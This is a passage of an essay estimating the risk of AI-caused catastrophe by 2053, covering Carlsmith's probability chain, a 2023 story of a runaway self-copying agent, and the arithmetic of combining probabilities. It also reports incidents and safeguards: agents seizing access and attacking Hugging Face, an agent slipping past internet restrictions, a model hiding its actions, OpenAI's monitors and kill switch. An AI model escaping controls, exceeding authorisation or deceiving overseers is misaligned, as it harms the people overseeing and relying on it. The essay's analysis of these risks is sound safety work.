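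The best-known estimate built from steps like these is in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He considered AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they would gain from power over people, and can outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as science, strategy or hacking. He gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

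| Premise, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
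| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. A year later, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. He acknowledged that the exact figure meant little. When he put low and high estimates into the chain, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

Carlsmith's original probabilities for the first four premises multiply to about 13.5%, so by his estimates misaligned systems were more than twice as likely to do a trillion dollars of damage as to take power permanently. A trillion dollars is a thousand times the lowest threshold for catastrophe.

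Some of the estimates in the chain need updating, because AI systems now prove famous theorems and break into companies, and developers compete to sell agents. If the first two premises are set to 100% and the others are unchanged, the product of all the probabilities rises to about 10%. This correction is incomplete, because the events of 2026 also bear on the later premises. OpenAI's agents sought access that nobody had given them, which makes power-seeking more plausible, but people did stop them.

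Carlsmith's chain covers only misaligned systems that seek power. The five conditions are looser, so that they also cover criminals, accidents and smaller disasters.

### What would make each condition true or false

The condition most likely to be met is that agents become able to run long projects. If METR's trend continues, then before the end of this decade agents will be able to complete software tasks that take people a year. Agents would remain unable to run long projects for all thirty years only if progress nearly stopped, or if their skill at tasks with checkable answers never carried over to work that needs judgement.

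Some destructive projects need little judgement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, considered a swarm of agents as misaligned as the ones that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers under common control). He thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. The 12 months end in September 2027, but he was writing about what agents could do, so the absence of such an attack by then would not prove him wrong.

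Whether agents will have standing access to power grids, payment systems and hospitals depends on thousands of separate decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the most safety-critical organisations to adopt AI slowly, over decades, but nearly three decades remain before 2053. For agents to still lack this access then, organisations would have to keep their permissions narrow the whole time, and the organisations' software would have to stop agents from taking more access than they were given, which OpenAI's software failed to do.

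Criminals already use agents to steal data and money, and they will keep trying, so the trigger for a billion-dollar event already exists. The sceptics' case is much stronger at the higher thresholds, because few people want to kill a tenth of humanity and nobody has yet seen a model seek lasting power over people. Developers could make a catastrophe caused by misalignment very unlikely if they found a training method that reliably prevented misalignment and a way to check that the method had worked.

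Checking that a system is safe may be the harder part. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) adds a precondition to Carlsmith's argument, that some systems know they are AI systems and can tell whether they are in training or in use. Such a system could behave well until its developer released it, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's results on the blackmail test were an early sign of this. Even if careful developers trained their systems perfectly, criminals or cascades could still trigger a catastrophe.

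The extent of the damage would depend most on what agents could do in the physical world. Software failures have already cost billions, so an agent that nobody stopped could easily pass the lowest threshold. Whether agents could kill a tenth of humanity depends on who controls laboratories and weapons in the 2050s. Automated laboratories that made whatever an agent ordered would make this easier. Governments could keep it hard by screening DNA orders and maintaining water, power and food systems that people could run by hand.

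### A runaway agent, as imagined in 2023

Participants in an AI safety research programme described one version of the whole chain in a story published soon after Auto-GPT appeared. In the story, hobbyists build a network of specialised agents that give one another work. One group releases an agent that rewrites its own program to raise its scores on a set of tests. The group includes a routine to stop the agent from running copies of itself, but the agent treats the resulting error as a bug and gets round it. Copies spread to other people's servers.

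Defenders delete most of the copies, but those that are hardest to recognise survive, so the remaining copies become harder to find with each round of deletion. Companies switch off access to their large models, but some agents have already copied medium-sized models to servers they control. Agents fight over computing power, online services fail and blackouts spread. Eventually one of the strongest agents offers to restore order, and people accept. It comes to control most technical infrastructure while still pursuing its test scores.

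An example with invented numbers shows the effect of deletion. Suppose there are 10,000 copies, of which 100 are hard to recognise. Each day defenders delete 90% of the ordinary copies and 20% of the elusive ones, and then the survivors double. By the third day only about 490 copies remain, so the defenders would seem to be winning. But about 410 of those are elusive, and by the tenth day the total is back to about 11,000. Defenders could win only by finding more than half of the elusive copies each day.

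The writers did not offer the story as a prediction. One of the assumptions they listed was that open-source agents would grow into a major movement. They wrote that the events would become implausible if users mostly found the early programs disappointing and lost interest. Auto-GPT did disappoint users, but the movement came later, with free programs such as OpenClaw and ARTEX, and large companies built much of the infrastructure. The assumption has held in part, though agents do not yet routinely hire one another in an open market.

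They also assumed that no leading company would build general AI first, and by most definitions none has yet. Their most speculative assumption was that agents could improve and copy themselves enough to spread across the internet. No known incident fits that description. OpenAI's agents depended on OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI could shut the agents down.

The scenario is most convincing about the trigger, since agents in 2026 did treat security barriers as obstacles to a good score. It is least convincing about access to hardware. A copy of a capable model needs expensive processors and a lot of electricity. Someone pays for both, and an owner whose servers are running at full capacity for a stranger has a reason to investigate.

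### Two sets of numbers

The probabilities in this table are illustrative, not survey results. They refer to a global catastrophe, and each one applies only if the conditions above it hold.

| Condition | Worried view | Sceptical view |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can run long hostile or runaway projects | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| They have standing access to systems that matter | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Something sets them going | 0.7 | 0.1 |
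| People fail to stop them in time | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| The damage passes the threshold | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| All five | 12% | 0.006% |

No single number in the sceptical column is extreme, yet the result is about 1,900 times lower than the worried one. Ability and access contribute very little to that gap, because accepting the worried figures for both would raise the sceptic's total only to 0.02%. Even if benchmark results settled what agents can do, the two totals would therefore remain far apart. If the worried person adopted only the sceptic's figure for people failing to stop the agents, their total would fall from 12% to 1.2%, close to the expert panel's figure for 2050.

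Multiplying probabilities like this can make the result too high or too low. Carlsmith warns that adding premises tends to lower the final probability, because people are reluctant to call anything nearly certain. Someone who assigns 80% to each of five steps gets 33%. If they split every step in two and still assign 80% to each, they get 11% for the same scenario. Carlsmith tested his own chain by compressing it into three premises and again got about 5%, but he was already used to thinking in terms of the longer version.

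Steps can also share a cause. Suppose the world will be either careful or careless about AI, with equal probability, and each of the last three conditions has a 60% chance of holding in a careless world and a 10% chance in a careful one. Each condition's average chance is 35%, and multiplying the three averages gives about 4%. But all three hold 21.6% of the time in a careless world and 0.1% of the time in a careful one, so the correct answer is the average of those two figures, about 11%. Someone who learned that a dangerous agent was loose should conclude that the world was probably careless, and raise their estimate of the chance that nobody would stop it. Carlsmith doubts that people make this adjustment well in their heads.

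A single chain of events can also leave out other routes to catastrophe. If misalignment, malicious use and cascades each had an independent 4% chance of causing one, the combined chance would be about 11.5%.

Carlsmith more broadly doubted his own chain of argument because it describes one very specific future, and such visions are usually wrong. He also noted that most of his friends and colleagues were already worried about AI.

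### Small yearly chances over thirty years

A risk that looks negligible in any one year can become substantial over thirty. If the yearly chance of catastrophe is r and stays the same, the chance of at least one catastrophe in thirty years is

P = 1 − (1 − r)^30

| Yearly chance | Chance over thirty years | Chance of none from March 2023 to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% | 99.6% |
| 1% | 26% | 96% |
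| 10% | 96% | 68% |

The last column shows why the years without a catastrophe so far are only weak evidence about the risk. Someone who in 2023 thought yearly chances of 0.1% and 1% equally likely should now favour the lower one by about 51 to 49. By the usual statistical standard, the record rules out only yearly chances above roughly 55%, which hardly anyone has proposed.

A constant rate is also unlikely. If the chance starts at 0.01% a year and doubles every five years as agents gain ability and access, the thirty-year total is again about 3%, but more than half of it falls in the last five years and almost none in the first four. The rate could just as well fall. If the danger is greatest when agents are already capable but defences are still poor, most of the risk may lie in the next few years, and the risk remaining after surviving them would be much lower than the constant-rate formula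 implies.

### Stopping an agent that is already running

OpenAI has changed most since the Hugging Face attack. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as it writes and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes, and staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

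A system called Control Room then stops the job. Every research job must get authorisation from it before a model produces any output (Raj 2026, *Stopped in 35 secs*). Once someone orders a halt, the job stops getting output within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, all jobs lose access. The design does not rely on the agent's own program to obey stop commands, which the Meta researcher's agent failed to do.

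Together these steps take about an hour. OpenAI took nine days to realise that its agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers, so a one-hour response would have prevented most of that attack, but it would have been far too slow for the flash crash, which took minutes. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds start only once somebody has decided to intervene, and that OpenAI has published no independent test results. Detection remains the weak point. Research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect its real motives (Fortune, 2026).

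Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing OpenAI needs for the work it monitors, so a rival that skipped it could run about a fifth more work on the same machines. Carlsmith calls this kind of overhead an alignment tax and expects it to put careful developers at a disadvantage.

### Pauses and waiting periods

In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its newest models and kept its largest planned training run on hold. In September it paused training of its most capable models again because, despite stronger controls, an agent had got through a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. The same month it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been less honest than its predecessor about its own actions and had gone beyond what users authorised, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra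 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that teams of the company's strongest models continually try to break out. Carlsmith had expected "warning shots" to cause corrections like these, as accidents did with nuclear power. OpenAI gave up time and a product, which is real evidence that companies will slow down, at least when they have just had a scare.

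Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later models. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company can check either promise. Anthropic chose the original date and decides when the work is good enough to resume. The company had told investors about the delay in October, a month before its chief executive presented it as a safety measure.

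The estimated delays are short. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the six-week pause postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because other research continues. Amodei has also proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026) find in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that researchers would carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. They used the same model of AI progress as Lifland, so the two results are not independent.

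Amodei had hoped that slowing down would give "an extra year or two", but 126 days is about a third of a year and about 1% of the whole period to 2053. A delay that short hardly affects whether dangerous abilities arrive within thirty years. It could still matter if developers used it to finish a safeguard that would otherwise have come too late. Amodei argues that they now could, whereas in 2023 models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how dangerous ones would behave.

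Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower AI development. No company can sustain that alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that all the laboratories might prefer a slower race, but each one loses ground if it slows down and the others don't. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, but it would help only if it could hold its members to an agreement.

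### Laws and agreements between countries

Governments can impose a slowdown on every company at once. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with American export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to fine developers of general-purpose models and restrict the sale of those models.

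The main model in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased, so laws aimed at products can miss the most dangerous stage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its duties under the European and Californian laws, applies to released models and only in some cases to internal ones, where the concern is that a model might evade oversight. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that American law should go further. Companies would have to assess the risks before training a frontier model or using it internally, submit to outside testing, and give independent evaluators roughly the access an employee has. The government could block training as well as sales.

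Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of this but doubts it would bind a company that wanted to evade it. He says Anthropic itself wrote one safety framework to satisfy California and keeps another as its real policy, and that evaluators already inside laboratories have not received the full access they were promised. Common Dreams reports in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligent AI outright. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that federal legislation has largely stalled. That could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, though the White House may resist.

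An American law would leave China free to continue. Amodei's proposal for a slowdown met hostility in both Washington and Beijing in September. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes President Trump's reply that "whoever wins AI wins", and a Chinese newspaper's charge that the plan was meant to hold back China's AI. The two governments have since moved towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could save hours when an agent is spreading across borders, but it does not limit what either country builds.

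Thirty years is long enough for politics to shift, and a bad accident could change what voters and governments will accept. Carlsmith points out that countries already avoid human cloning and have built fewer nuclear weapons than he would have predicted in 1950. Such corrections need time between the first serious accident and an irreversible one, and there may be little time if AI systems speed up their own development.

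### Models that nobody can recall

Nearly all of these brakes depend on a company controlling the model. Control Room can cut off a job at OpenAI but has no effect on a model that someone has downloaded. The developer can't withdraw that copy, update its safeguards or see what it is doing, and whoever downloaded it can remove the safeguards. When a company holds back a dangerous ability, defenders have only a few months to prepare before downloadable models catch up.

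Governments could forbid the release of the most capable models, but many companies oppose restrictions. In July 2026 nearly every major technology company signed an open letter asking the American government to protect open-source AI, according to The AI Daily Brief. Nvidia and Microsoft led the effort, and Anthropic did not sign.

There is a case against banning open models on safety grounds as well as commercial ones. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) describes how a Chinese open model helped the defenders after American models had broken into Hugging Face. A ban would have deprived Hugging Face of that model without affecting the attacking models, which belonged to a company that kept its best models closed.

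Downloaded models still need computers, so cloud companies can cut off a customer and police can seize servers. These measures work best against large operations in countries that cooperate. They become harder each time developers achieve the same ability on cheaper hardware, and an ability that needs a data centre in 2026 may need far less by the 2050s. By then, people will be able to run today's best models without anyone's permission, so protection against those models' abilities will have to come mainly from secure software, screened DNA orders and limits on what agents can reach.
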